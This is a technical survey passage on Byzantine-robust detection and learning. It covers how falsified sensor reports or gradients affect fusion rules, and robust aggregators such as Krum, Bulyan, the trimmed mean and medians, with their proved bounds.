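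More sensors help as long as α stays below one half. In a large network of n sensors, the error probability of the best rule shrinks roughly like e^(−nC), where C, the Chernoff information, measures how much a single report reveals. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014) proved that Byzantine sensors reduce C the most by reversing every decision when α is below 0.5. In the example, C falls from 0.51 to 0.054, so the network needs more than nine times as many sensors for the same error probability.

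When α is above one half, the attackers do worse by reversing every decision than by reversing only some. If α were 0.8 and they reversed every decision, the centre would receive a 1 in 26% of reports when the signal is present and in 74% when it is absent, and a centre that knew this could simply reverse every report. If the attackers instead reversed five in eight of their decisions, the two probabilities would be equal.

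### Attackers who know the truth

In *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, Marano, Matta and Tong (2009) considered a stronger attacker, whose sensors cooperate and know whether the signal is present. Kailkhura and colleagues object that no real attacker would know this, though they accept that the assumption gives a bound on the damage.

For one-bit reports the blinding fraction is easy to derive. The most confusing thing such sensors can do is send 0 whenever the signal is present and 1 whenever it is absent. The centre then receives a 1 with probability (1 − α)P_d in the one case and (1 − α)P_f + α in the other. These are equal when

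$$\alpha = \frac{P_d - P_f}{1 + P_d - P_f}.$$

With P_d = 0.9 and P_f = 0.1, this limit is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. Three Byzantine sensors out of seven fall just below it, and four exceed it. Unlike the limit of one half, it depends on the quality of the honest sensors. If they detect 60% of signals and raise false alarms 40% of the time, one Byzantine sensor in six is enough to blind the centre, whereas attackers who had to rely on equally poor readings would still need half of the sensors.

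Besides single-bit reports, Marano and his co-authors studied reports with several levels, for which they found the most damaging attack by a procedure called water-filling. Suppose each detector sends a score from 1 to 4 and 20% of the detectors are Byzantine. Each score has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability when the signal is present divided by its probability when the signal is absent. The further this ratio is from 1, the more the score reveals about whether the signal is present.

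| Score | Honest probability, signal absent | Honest probability, signal present | Likelihood ratio without attack | Likelihood ratio under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 | 1.8 |

The attackers weaken the strongest evidence first. When the signal is present, they send low scores, starting with score 1 until its ratio has risen from 0.10 to 0.50, the ratio of score 2. They then divide their remaining reports between the two scores so that both ratios rise together, reaching 0.56 when the reports run out. When the signal is absent, they do the same with scores 4 and 3. Under attack, a score of 4 makes the signal less than twice as plausible, instead of ten times as plausible.

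The same reasoning gives the blinding fraction for such scores, with P_d − P_f replaced by the total variation distance d, the largest difference that the presence of the signal makes to the probability of any set of scores. In the table, scores 3 and 4 together give the largest difference, 0.6, so the blinding fraction is d/(1 + d) = 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. Since d cannot exceed 1, the blinding fraction cannot exceed one half.

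### Why always lying is not always the best attack

The attacker's best strategy depends on what the attacker and the centre know about each other. Kailkhura and colleagues first considered an attacker who does not know the threshold K and tries to make each report wrong as often as possible. With P_d = 0.8, P_f = 0.1 and a signal that is present half of the time, the attacker should reverse every decision. If the signal is present 90% of the time, the attacker should change every 1 to a 0 but leave the 0s alone, because two out of three "absent" decisions are already wrong and reversing them would help the centre.

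An attacker who knows that the centre uses a fixed majority rule may also do best by lying in only one direction, at least when α is not too large. If the centre instead knows the attack and picks the best K in response, the attacker does the most harm by always lying in both directions, for any α up to one half. All these results concern a single decision.

The centre can learn over several decisions which nodes are falsifying their reports. In *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015), the centre collects reports on a series of events before deciding about any of them. For every possible series of true answers, it calculates how probable the reports would be, averaged over all the sets of nodes that might be Byzantine. It then chooses the series that makes the reports most probable. This rule does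 not have to identify particular nodes as Byzantine, but it effectively flips the reports of a node that seems to reverse everything. Such a node is as useful as an honest one once the centre has recognised it, whereas a node that reverses its decisions at random half of the time provides no information.

In their simulations, the attacker's best choice changes for this reason. With seven Byzantine nodes out of 16 and four decisions to make, the centre was wrong 3.6% of the time when these nodes always reversed their reports and 0.45% when they reversed them at random. With four Byzantine nodes out of ten and ten decisions, it was wrong 0.11% of the time when they always reversed their reports and 1.0% when they did so at random. In both cases the centre knew the number of Byzantine nodes and how often they lied.

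Attackers would hardly announce how often they lie. Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines*, therefore treated the matter as a game, in which the attacker chooses a reversal probability and the centre guesses it. At an equilibrium neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. They looked for equilibria by simulating 20 nodes that each err 10% of the time, with 50,000 trials for each reversal probability, so these are numerical findings and not theorems. The centre's error rates at equilibrium were:

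| Byzantine nodes among 20 | Simple majority | Best rule, 4 decisions together | Best rule, 10 decisions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 9 | 28% | 5.5% | 0.16% |

With six Byzantine nodes, the attacker should always reverse reports at random, because the centre can easily identify liars when there are so few. With nine Byzantine nodes and four decisions, the attacker should reverse every report. With nine nodes and ten decisions, the attacker should choose between these two strategies with nearly equal probability, because the centre could exploit either one if it knew which to expect.

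Discarding reports from suspicious nodes, a common defence, was less effective. With nine Byzantine nodes and four decisions, the better of two such schemes erred 12.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the best rule.

Much of this gain depends on the centre knowing exactly how many nodes are Byzantine. When each of the 20 nodes was independently Byzantine with probability 40%, the majority rule erred 24% of the time and the best rule 19%, and increasing the number of decisions from four to ten barely helped. The average number of Byzantine nodes was still eight, as in the middle row of the table, but there was about a one-in-four chance that ten or more were Byzantine, which no rule can make up for.

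The method also requires a lot of computation. The number of possible answers doubles with each additional decision, so the simulations stopped at ten decisions. Averaging over all sets of Byzantine nodes is less of a problem. For nine Byzantine nodes out of 20, there are 167,960 such sets, but Abrardo and colleagues reduced the work to about a hundred steps by reusing partial results.

### Security and efficiency

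Most detection networks are not under attack most of the time, so a rule that distrusts its sensors may often waste good evidence. *Binary Hypothesis Testing With Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Yan and Mo, 2018) works out how much performance a rule must give up in the absence of an attack in order to resist one. The sensors report repeatedly, so the error probability falls exponentially with the number of rounds. A rule's efficiency is the rate of this fall when every sensor is honest, and its security is the rate under the worst possible attack. The attacker knows the rule and the true hypothesis, controls up to f sensors, and can coordinate them to send anything.

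In terms of the Chernoff information C of a single report, Ren and colleagues proved that no rule can exceed

$$\text{efficiency} = nC, \qquad \text{security} = (n-2f)\,C.$$

The 2f arises for much the same reason that three generals cannot cope with one traitor. The attacker can make f sensors behave as though the signal were present when it is absent, and f different sensors behave as though it were absent when it is present. In both cases the first f sensors indicate a signal and the second f indicate none, so the centre can learn only from the other n − 2f. If f is half of n or more, every rule has zero security.

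This limit of one half is higher than the 44% that blinds a centre when attackers know the truth, because Ren's centre can follow each sensor over many rounds. A long record from an honest sensor is almost conclusive, so the distance d between the two situations approaches 1, and the blinding fraction d/(1 + d) approaches one half.

The Chair-Varshney rule is ideal without an attacker but can fail completely under attack. Suppose that each of nine sensors, when honest, reports a 1 with probability 0.6 if the signal is present and 0.02 if it is absent, the values in Ren and colleagues' numerical example. A 1 adds 3.4 to the total, because false alarms are rare, while a 0 subtracts only 0.9. If the signal is absent and two captured sensors keep sending 1s, they add 6.8 in every round, while the seven honest sensors subtract 5.7 on average. The total therefore grows without limit, and the centre's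 computed probability that the signal is present approaches 1.

The rule that Ren and colleagues proposed keeps a separate record for each sensor:

1. The centre averages the evidence from each sensor over all rounds so far.
2. It measures how badly these averages fit "signal absent", leaving out the f sensors that fit worst. If the remaining misfit is below a set threshold, it declares the signal absent.
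3. Otherwise it does the same for "signal present".
4. If neither explanation fits well enough, it adds up all the evidence as if every sensor were honest.

The threshold determines how much efficiency the designer gives up for security, and Ren and colleagues proved that no other rule offers a better exchange. For some sensors there is nothing to give up. If the sensors make both kinds of error equally often, as the seven detectors do, the rule reaches the highest efficiency and the highest security together. With f = 2 and detectors that are right 90% of the time, the rates per round are:

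| Rule | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all votes from all rounds | 3.6 | 0.77 |
| Leave out the two highest and two lowest averages | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Ren and colleagues' rule | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Under attack, the plain majority rule needs roughly 18 rounds to reduce the error probability to one in a million, while Ren and colleagues' rule needs roughly nine. The majority rule adds all the votes together, which discards the information about which detector sent each one.

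Ren and colleagues also asked what a designer gains by fully protecting some sensors from capture. With s protected sensors, the maximum security is the larger of (n − 2f)C and sC. If two of the seven detectors may be Byzantine, protecting up to three others does not raise the maximum, because redundancy among the detectors already brings it to 3C. If three may be Byzantine, protecting two others doubles the maximum from C to 2C.

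### Detection without a trusted centre

If detectors without a fusion centre first run an agreement protocol on every vote, each honest detector acts as its own fusion centre, and the error rates for the seven-detector vote apply unchanged. The column for attackers who always vote wrongly is the safer one to use, because a Byzantine detector may wait to see the honest votes before sending its own, and it can learn much more about the truth from them than from its own reading.

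Repeated averaging between neighbours, as in the system of Toulouse and colleagues, avoids the cost of full agreement. But it removes the protection that one-bit reports provide, because a number can be as large as the liar wants. *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (2015) gives the condition for blinding such a network. Let g be the difference that a real signal makes to an honest detector's average measurement. Each Byzantine detector shifts its own measurement by D in the misleading direction with probability P. If all measurements have equal weight, the signal no longer makes any difference to the network's average when

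$$\frac{f}{n} = \frac{g}{2PD}.$$

The blinding fraction is not fixed here, because a small number of attackers can compensate with larger lies. If D is ten times g and the attackers always lie, one detector in 20 is enough to blind the system. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) describes a simulated network of 20 nodes in which two falsified measurements led the whole network, including the honest nodes, to agree that a signal was present when there was none.

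The condition describes when the average fails, but the individual measurements can still expose a lie. Someone who saw all 20 numbers would notice one that was ten times too far from the rest. Leaving out extreme values before averaging restores a limit on how much each liar can shift the result, a limit that one-bit reports always impose.

*Proximal Byzantine Agreement* (2025), by Shadmon and Arden, takes this approach for measurements that consist of several numbers, such as a position. Their protocol puts accuracy, which means closeness to the true value, ahead of close agreement. Honest values are the true value plus random noise, and Byzantine values can be anything. A node, or a client that wants to use the data, proceeds as follows:

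1. It collects s + f values, where s is at least 2f + 1.
2. For each group of s values among them, it finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the values in the group.
3. It scores how closely each group gathers around its median and outputs the median of the best group.
4. It also states a radius around the output within which the median of the honest values must lie.

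A minority of false values can move a geometric median only a limited distance, which makes the radius possible. A control system can refuse to act when the radius is too large. To avoid waiting forever for silent nodes, the protocol needs n ≥ 4f + 1, however many numbers each measurement contains. Established protocols for agreeing on vectors need (d + 2)f + 1 nodes for d numbers. In simulations with one Byzantine node and symmetric noise, the new protocol was about as accurate with five nodes as an established one with 13. When the data were skewed, it was more accurate than the alternatives with the same small number of nodes.

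Nodes that receive different sets of values can reach different results. If the groups are large enough, the distance between these results is bounded, but the bound depends on how noisy the honest values are, and no further exchange of messages reduces it. Shadmon and Arden accept this because repeated averaging, which would bring the nodes closer together, would also obscure the original measurements and make the stated radius less reliable. Their protocol is therefore better suited to a controller that needs a good estimate than to a group of detectors that must all take the same action.

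### Independent errors, known rates and a bound on the liars

These results depend heavily on the sensors being independent. Error rates fall exponentially with the number of sensors only because each honest sensor adds new evidence. If 5% of attacks use a method that none of the seven detectors can recognise, the group misses at least those 5%, however the reports are combined. The results for repeated decisions also need independence over time. Abrardo and colleagues, for example, assume that each event is unrelated to the one before, although an intrusion under way now will probably still be under way a minute later. Ren and colleagues leave sensors with dependent measurements to future work.

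The fusion centre must be honest, receive every report unaltered, and know P_d and P_f. Assuming that it knows these probabilities is reasonable for radios that look for a free frequency, but less so for intrusion detection, where the intruder can look for an attack that the detectors recognise poorly. If P_d falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while P_f stays at 0.1, the blinding fraction for attackers who know the truth falls from 44% to 33%, so an intruder who is harder to detect can capture fewer detectors and still blind the fusion centre.

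The requirement that the centre know α is easier to relax. Kailkhura and colleagues showed that, in large networks, a test designed for an upper bound on α performs at least as well when the true α is smaller as when it equals the bound. Ren and colleagues similarly extended their rule to allow first for f captured sensors and then for successively fewer. However, a higher bound lowers the maximum security. In a network of 101 sensors, the maximum falls from 81C when the rule allows for 10 Byzantine sensors to C when it allows for 50.

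## Proofs about training: combining gradients when some are false

A false vote changes a count by one, but a false gradient can be as large as its sender likes. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker can therefore dictate the result of averaging. The same is true of any other linear combination, in which the server multiplies each vector Vᵢ by a fixed non-zero weight λᵢ and adds up the products. To make the result equal any vector U, worker n sends

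$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

Adding this vector to the sum cancels everything the other workers sent and leaves U. For example, if two honest workers send 3 and 4 and a third wants the average to be −10, it sends −37. To hit an exact target, the Byzantine worker must know the other vectors, as Blanchard and colleagues assume. Without that knowledge, it can still move the average arbitrarily far. Changing the weights does not help, because the server would have to give the Byzantine worker a weight of zero without knowing which worker it is.

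Distributing the computation would be pointless if every worker repeated all of it. The workers could instead agree on an update that one of them proposes, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that the others could not check whether the proposer had computed it from real data. Protocols for approximate agreement on vectors are also impractical, because the computing time of one such protocol grows like nᵈ for n workers and vectors of d numbers. With seven workers and only ten parameters, that is about 280 million steps.

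The alternative keeps the trusted server and the division of work but replaces the average with a robust aggregation rule, whose output a few false vectors cannot move far. Workers that report only to a trusted server cannot send different vectors to different recipients, so several of these rules need only n > 2f, whereas agreement with oral messages needs n > 3f.

### Medians and trimmed means

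Suppose seven workers train a model with one parameter. Five honest workers send the gradients 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which have a mean of 1.04, and two Byzantine workers each send −100. The average of all seven is −27.8, so the server would move the parameter a long way in the wrong direction.

The coordinate-wise median treats each coordinate of the vectors separately. The server sorts the n values for a coordinate and takes the middle one, which is 1.0 here. For the trimmed mean, the server also sorts the values, but it drops the f lowest and the f highest and averages the remaining n − 2f. With f = 2, it drops the two lies and the honest values 1.1 and 1.2, and the average of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 is 0.97.

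Every value that survives the trimming lies between the lowest and the highest honest value. If a surviving value were higher than all the honest ones, it and the f values dropped above it would all be false, but at most f values are false. The same argument works for low values and for the median. The dishonest nodes still pulled the trimmed mean 0.07 below the honest mean. Sending 0.8 instead of −100 would have had the same effect, because the order of the values would have been the same.

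Taking the median of each coordinate separately can fail even without an attacker. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), and the model doesn't change. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. It resists false vectors because it is the point where the pulls of all the vectors balance, and each vector in effect pulls with the same force, whatever its distance. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it gives 1.0 in the earlier single-parameter example. In higher dimensions it is hard to compute exactly, so the server has to approximate it.

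### Krum and MultiKrum

The server could also pick one of the vectors it received, such as the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two Byzantine workers can defeat this rule. In the example, one sends −100 and the other sends −15.8, which is then exactly the average of all seven values. The server selects −15.8 because no point has a smaller sum of squared distances to the seven values than their average.

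A server that averaged the n − f vectors closest together would be much harder to fool, but it would have to search a huge number of possible groups. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, calculated that 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, form about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ such groups. A server checking a billion groups per second would need more than five months for one update.

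Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, is a cheap substitute for this search:

1. For each vector, the server finds the n − f − 2 other vectors closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to these neighbours. The sum is the vector's score.
3. It uses the vector with the lowest score as the update and ignores the rest.

With seven workers and f = 2, each vector has three neighbours. The two values of 1.0 score 0.02 each, 1.1 scores 0.03, 0.9 scores 0.06 and 1.2 scores 0.09. Each −100 scores more than 20,000 because, although the other −100 is at distance zero, its other two neighbours are honest. Krum therefore outputs 1.0. The value −15.8 from the trick above would score more than 800.

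Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3. It may still select a Byzantine vector, and the hard part of the proof is to show that this vector is harmless. The selected vector's score is no higher than that of any honest vector. Each honest vector has f + 1 non-neighbours, at least one of which is honest, so all its neighbours, including any Byzantine ones, are at least as close to it as that honest non-neighbour. Distances between honest vectors therefore limit the honest scores, which in turn limit the score of the selected vector.

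Krum uses only one vector, so it discards most of the honest workers' vectors. Even if no worker is Byzantine, its update is about as noisy as a single worker's. MultiKrum computes the same scores but averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. In the example, it gives 1.03 for m = 3 and 1.04, exactly the honest mean, for m = 5.

### How small the noise must be

The original guarantee for Krum is about direction. Let g be the true gradient, ‖g‖ its length, d the number of parameters and σ the typical error in one coordinate of an honest worker's vector. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the honest workers draw independent samples from the same data. They proved that Krum's output, averaged over the random samples, then lies within a distance η√d σ of the true gradient, where

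$$\eta(n,f)=\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}.$$

The update points on average in a useful direction as long as this distance is less than the length of the gradient:

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|.$$

For example, if the true gradient has length 10 and the average update is at most 6 away from it, their directions differ by at most 37 degrees. If the gradient has length 5, a deviation of 6 could reverse the update. A second requirement limits the size of the output so that rare, huge steps don't undo the progress.

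The condition is strict. For seven workers with f = 2, η is about 7.3, so the noise in an honest vector, √d σ, must be less than 14% of the gradient's length. For 70 workers with f = 20, η is about 40 and the limit is 2.5%. The condition becomes harder to meet as the group grows, whereas the plain average of the honest workers' vectors would become more accurate.

This condition is even harder to meet for large models. With a million parameters and an error of 0.01 in each coordinate, the noise has length 10, and with seven workers the gradient must be longer than 73. The factor √d would not matter if the gradient's length always grew as fast, but a parameter whose true gradient is near zero adds noise while adding almost nothing to the gradient's length.

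Workers can reduce the noise by averaging over more examples, but to halve σ they need four times as many per step. If the gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length, they need a hundred times as many to keep the same ratio of noise to gradient length.

The gradient shrinks because the goal of training is a point where it is zero. The noise usually does not disappear there, since individual examples still pull the parameters in different directions when their average pull is zero. So the condition must fail near the end of training. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledged this, and read their theorem as guaranteeing only that training reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most η√d σ and the error is "almost flat", not that it reaches a minimum.

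In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) made the same concession for later rules but considered it harmless in practice, because engineers commonly stop training when accuracy on separate test data starts to fall. An attack that works only after convergence would then come too late. This argument requires the noise condition to hold until training stops, which their experiments did not measure. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, however, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) wrote that real training often violates the assumption that noise vanishes along with the gradient. They avoided this assumption by having workers send running averages of their gradients.

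If a condition of the theorem does not hold, the theorem no longer rules out a harmful update, but this does not prove that Krum fails. Experiments would have to show whether an attacker can exploit the gap.

### Bulyan and lies in a single coordinate

Even where the condition holds, the guarantee applies to the vector as a whole, so it allows a large error in a single coordinate. In the model with a million parameters, an honest vector is typically off by 0.01 in each coordinate, which puts it at a distance of 10 from the true gradient. A Byzantine vector could match the true gradient in every coordinate except one and be off by 10 there. It would be just as close as the honest vectors, but its error in that coordinate would be a thousand times as large as theirs. In general, with d parameters, an attacker can make the error in one coordinate about √d times as large as an honest vector's.

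El Mhamdi and colleagues argued that this matters for neural networks, whose error has many low points of different quality. An attacker may not be able to stop training from reaching a flat region, but can steer it towards a bad one. Their remedy, Bulyan, combines selection by distance with a check on every coordinate:

1. The server runs Krum, or another robust rule, and moves the winning vector to a separate list. It repeats this with the remaining vectors until the list contains n − 2f of them.
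2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the values on the list.
3. It averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

With 11 workers and f = 2, the server selects seven vectors. In each coordinate, it averages the three values closest to the median and leaves out the other four. At most two of the seven vectors are Byzantine, so each median lies between honest values. At least two of the four omitted values are honest, so a false value enters the average only if it is at least as close to the median as some honest value is. If the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates, the possible error in each coordinate falls by a factor of about √d, to the size of the usual error in an honest value.

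Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3. The later version by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, which combines Bulyan with MultiKrum, selects only n − 2f − 2 vectors, so that Krum always has at least 2f + 3 to choose from. Bulyan does not prevent dishonest nodes from introducing small errors in many coordinates at once, and an error of 0.01 in each of a million coordinates gives an error vector of length 10.

| Rule | Smallest n for f Byzantine workers | Largest f for 100 workers | Computing time per update grows like |
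|---|---|---|---|
| Average | tolerates none | 0 | nd |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2f + 1 | 49 | nd |
| Trimmed mean | 2f + 1 | 49 | nd |
| Geometric median | 2f + 1 | 49 | nearly nd, for an approximation |
| Krum, MultiKrum | 2f + 3 | 48 | n²(d + log n) |
| Bulyan with Krum | 4f + 3 | 24 | n²d |

Krum and MultiKrum also work with n = 2f + 1 if they are modified slightly to count one more neighbour for each vector. Their computing time includes a factor of n² because they compare every pair of vectors. None of the rules has a computing time that grows with d², which would be impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

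The n² factor matters less than it seems for small groups of workers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues timed the rules on a graphics processor, which can calculate many distances in parallel. MultiKrum was faster than a standard implementation of the coordinate-wise median with up to 17 workers for vectors of ten million numbers, but only with up to seven for vectors of 100,000.

They also measured how the rules perform when nobody attacks. Eleven honest workers trained a network to recognise items of clothing in pictures, with f set to 2. MultiKrum and the combined version of Bulyan were almost as accurate as plain averaging. The median was noticeably less accurate because it makes poor use of the other workers' gradients. It needed more training steps or more examples per step to compensate.

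### The robustness coefficient

Another way to judge a rule leaves out the noise condition and the course of training. It compares the distance between the rule's output and the mean of the honest vectors with the spread of those vectors. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, require that for any vectors x₁ to xₙ and any set S of n − f of them, with mean x̄_S,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2 .$$

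The left side is the squared error of the rule F. The sum on the right, divided by n − f, is the spread of the vectors in S, meaning their average squared distance from their mean. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and a smaller κ means a better guarantee. The inequality must hold for every possible S because the honest workers' identities are unknown to the server.

In the example with seven workers, the spread of the honest values is 0.0104. The squared error is about half the spread for the trimmed mean, about 15% of it for the median, and about 80,000 times it for the plain average. The average's error would grow without limit if the false values did, so the average has no finite κ. The ratios for the trimmed mean and the median are only lower bounds on their κ, which must cover the worst possible inputs.

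If all honest workers send the same vector, any rule with a finite κ returns it, as a majority vote would, because the spread is zero. When honest vectors differ, κ limits how much error an attacker can cause relative to their spread. κ does not contain d, the number of parameters, but high dimensions remain a problem because the spread itself grows with d. The error is measured from the honest workers' mean, not from the true gradient, so if their data share a flaw, a rule can reproduce that mean perfectly and still give the model a bad update.

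No rule can make κ arbitrarily small. Suppose five of seven workers send 0, two send 1, and f = 2. If the five zeros are the honest values, they have no spread, so the rule must output exactly 0. But the honest values could also be three of the zeros and the two ones, which have a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.24. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so it must output 0 again, which gives a squared error of 0.16. So κ is at least 0.16/0.24, or two-thirds.

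The general proof is the same with n − f zeros and f ones. The second group of possible honest workers has n − 2f zeros and f ones, so its mean is f/(n − f) and its spread is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². An output of 0 then gives

$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{f^2/(n-f)^2}{f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2} \;=\; \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

If half or more of the workers may be Byzantine, the second group can consist entirely of ones. The rule would then have to output both 0 and 1 for the same input, so no finite κ is possible.

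Allouah and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this limit as long as f stays clearly below half of n. Its κ is at most

$$\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right),$$

which approaches zero as the share of Byzantine workers does. For Krum and both kinds of median, κ never becomes that small. Suppose 50 honest workers send −1, another 50 send 1, and one Byzantine worker also sends 1. The honest mean is 0 and the spread is 1. All three rules side with the majority of 51 and output 1, so κ is at least 1, although fewer than 1% of the workers are Byzantine. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and outputs about 0.01. Mixing each vector with its nearest neighbours beforehand can repair the other rules.

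### What is proved about MultiKrum

Engineers often prefer MultiKrum to Krum because it performs better in experiments. In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues proved a guarantee for a slower version of MultiKrum that runs Krum again after each selection, but they left open whether the guarantee still holds if the server computes the scores only once. In 2019 El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that it does, under the same kind of noise condition as for Krum.

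In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, published in February 2026, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues give what they describe as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. The proof is the first to bound MultiKrum's robustness coefficient directly, and it needs no condition on the noise. They also define κ* as the smallest κ that satisfies the robustness inequality, which makes it a fixed property of each rule. Earlier work called a rule robust for any κ large enough to satisfy the inequality, so two authors could give different values for the same rule.

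Their proof for the upper bound has two main steps. First, the m lowest scores cannot be higher on average than the scores of the honest vectors. If each score is the average squared distance to the n − f nearest vectors, counting the vector itself, the average honest score is at most twice the spread. Second, the n − f nearest vectors of any selected vector include at least n − 2f honest ones, so a vector with a low score must be near the honest mean. Together these steps give, for every m up to n − f,

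$$\kappa^* \le (\sqrt{2}+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}.$$

The leading factor is about 5.83. For Krum, which is MultiKrum with m = 1, it replaces the factor of 6 that Allouah and colleagues obtained. Counting more precisely how many of the m selected vectors can be Byzantine gives a tighter bound for large m. With 100 workers and f = 10, the upper bound stays at 6.6 until m reaches about 39, then falls to 2.6 at m = 90.

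For the lower bound at m = n − f, suppose seven workers send −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0.99 and 0.99, where the last two are Byzantine. The honest mean is −0.4. The false values are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest −1s are, so MultiKrum with m = 5 keeps the false values, discards the two −1s and outputs about 0.4. Its error is about twice what it would be if it had output 0. In general, this construction shows that κ* is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f, which is four times the lower bound that applies to every rule.

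With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, the proved bounds are:

| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| MultiKrum, m = 90 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |

The trimmed mean is provably better than Krum and both medians by this measure. MultiKrum's range overlaps with those of the trimmed mean and Krum, so the bounds do not determine whether it is worse than the trimmed mean or better than Krum.

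An older result settles the second comparison when there are very few Byzantine workers. Farhadkhani and colleagues had already limited the error of a slightly adapted MultiKrum, the same version that Bareilles and colleagues analyse, in terms of the largest distance between two honest vectors. For m = n − f, the error is at most

$$\frac{f}{n-f}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}\right)$$

times that distance. The square of the largest distance is never more than 2(n − f) times the spread, so this result also implies a finite κ. With ten Byzantine workers among 100, the implied bound is 9.4, much weaker than the new 2.6. With one among 100, it is 0.08, compared with 1.3 from the new proof, and Krum's κ is then at least 0.98. So MultiKrum is provably much better than Krum in that case. Bareilles and colleagues left open the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and both medians.

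## Proofs about the error that remains when honest workers differ

The robustness coefficient κ limits the error of an aggregation rule relative to the spread of the honest vectors. If all honest workers draw from the same data, larger samples reduce that spread. Hospitals or phones that train a model together hold different data, so their gradients differ, and Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that larger samples do not bring them closer together. The server then cannot tell dishonest workers from honest ones with unusual data, and no algorithm can eliminate the resulting error entirely.

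### Two sets of workers that could each be honest

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved this in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) by constructing two situations that look identical to the server. A small version has seven workers, at most two of them Byzantine, and a model with one parameter θ. The value θ = 10 best fits the data of workers 1 and 2, and θ = 0 best fits the data of the other five. Each worker's error is half the squared distance between θ and that worker's best value.

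If workers 6 and 7 are Byzantine, the honest workers are 1 to 5, and their average error is lowest at θ = 4. If instead workers 1 and 2 are Byzantine and have invented data that favour 10, the honest workers are 3 to 7, and their average error is lowest at θ = 0.

All seven workers follow the protocol in both situations. In every round, the server receives the same gradients in one situation as in the other, so it must end up with the same model. The best compromise is θ = 2, which has an average error on the honest workers' data 2 higher than the minimum in both situations. Any other value does worse in one of them. Excluding workers 1 and 2 would remove two honest workers with unusual data in the first situation and two liars in the second.

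A Byzantine worker doesn't have to invent data to do harm. In what Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack, all the Byzantine workers copy one honest worker's vector. The server cannot filter out the copies, because they are identical to an honest contribution, but they give that worker's data too much weight. In the earlier example with 101 workers, a single copy moved the outputs of Krum and both medians to 1, away from the honest mean of 0.

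### Measuring the differences with G and B

The error in the example depends on how far apart the workers' best values are. If the best value for workers 1 and 2 were 1,000 instead of 10, the unavoidable error would be 20,000 instead of 2. A proof that the error is limited must therefore assume a limit on how much honest workers differ.

Earlier proofs assumed that the spread of the honest gradients never exceeds a constant G², whatever the parameters. This assumption holds in the example, where the spread is 24 in the first situation and 0 in the second. But Allouah and colleagues showed that it can fail for least-squares regression, one of the simplest learning tasks, which minimises a model's squared prediction errors. Two honest workers with one data point each can have gradients of θ and 0. The spread is then θ²/4, which exceeds any constant once θ is large enough.

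They instead used a condition called (G,B)-dissimilarity, which lets the spread grow with the average gradient. If H is the set of n − f honest workers, gᵢ is the gradient of worker i and ḡ is the honest workers' mean gradient, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\bar g\|^2$$

for every possible setting of the parameters. The two workers in the regression example satisfy it with G = 0 and B = 1, because their mean gradient is θ/2, whose square is also θ²/4.

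G limits the disagreement that remains at the best model for the honest workers as a group, where their mean gradient is zero. This disagreement is zero if the same parameters are best for every honest worker, which can happen when a model is large enough to fit all their data. B limits how quickly the disagreement grows away from that point and mainly reflects differences in how steeply the workers' errors change.

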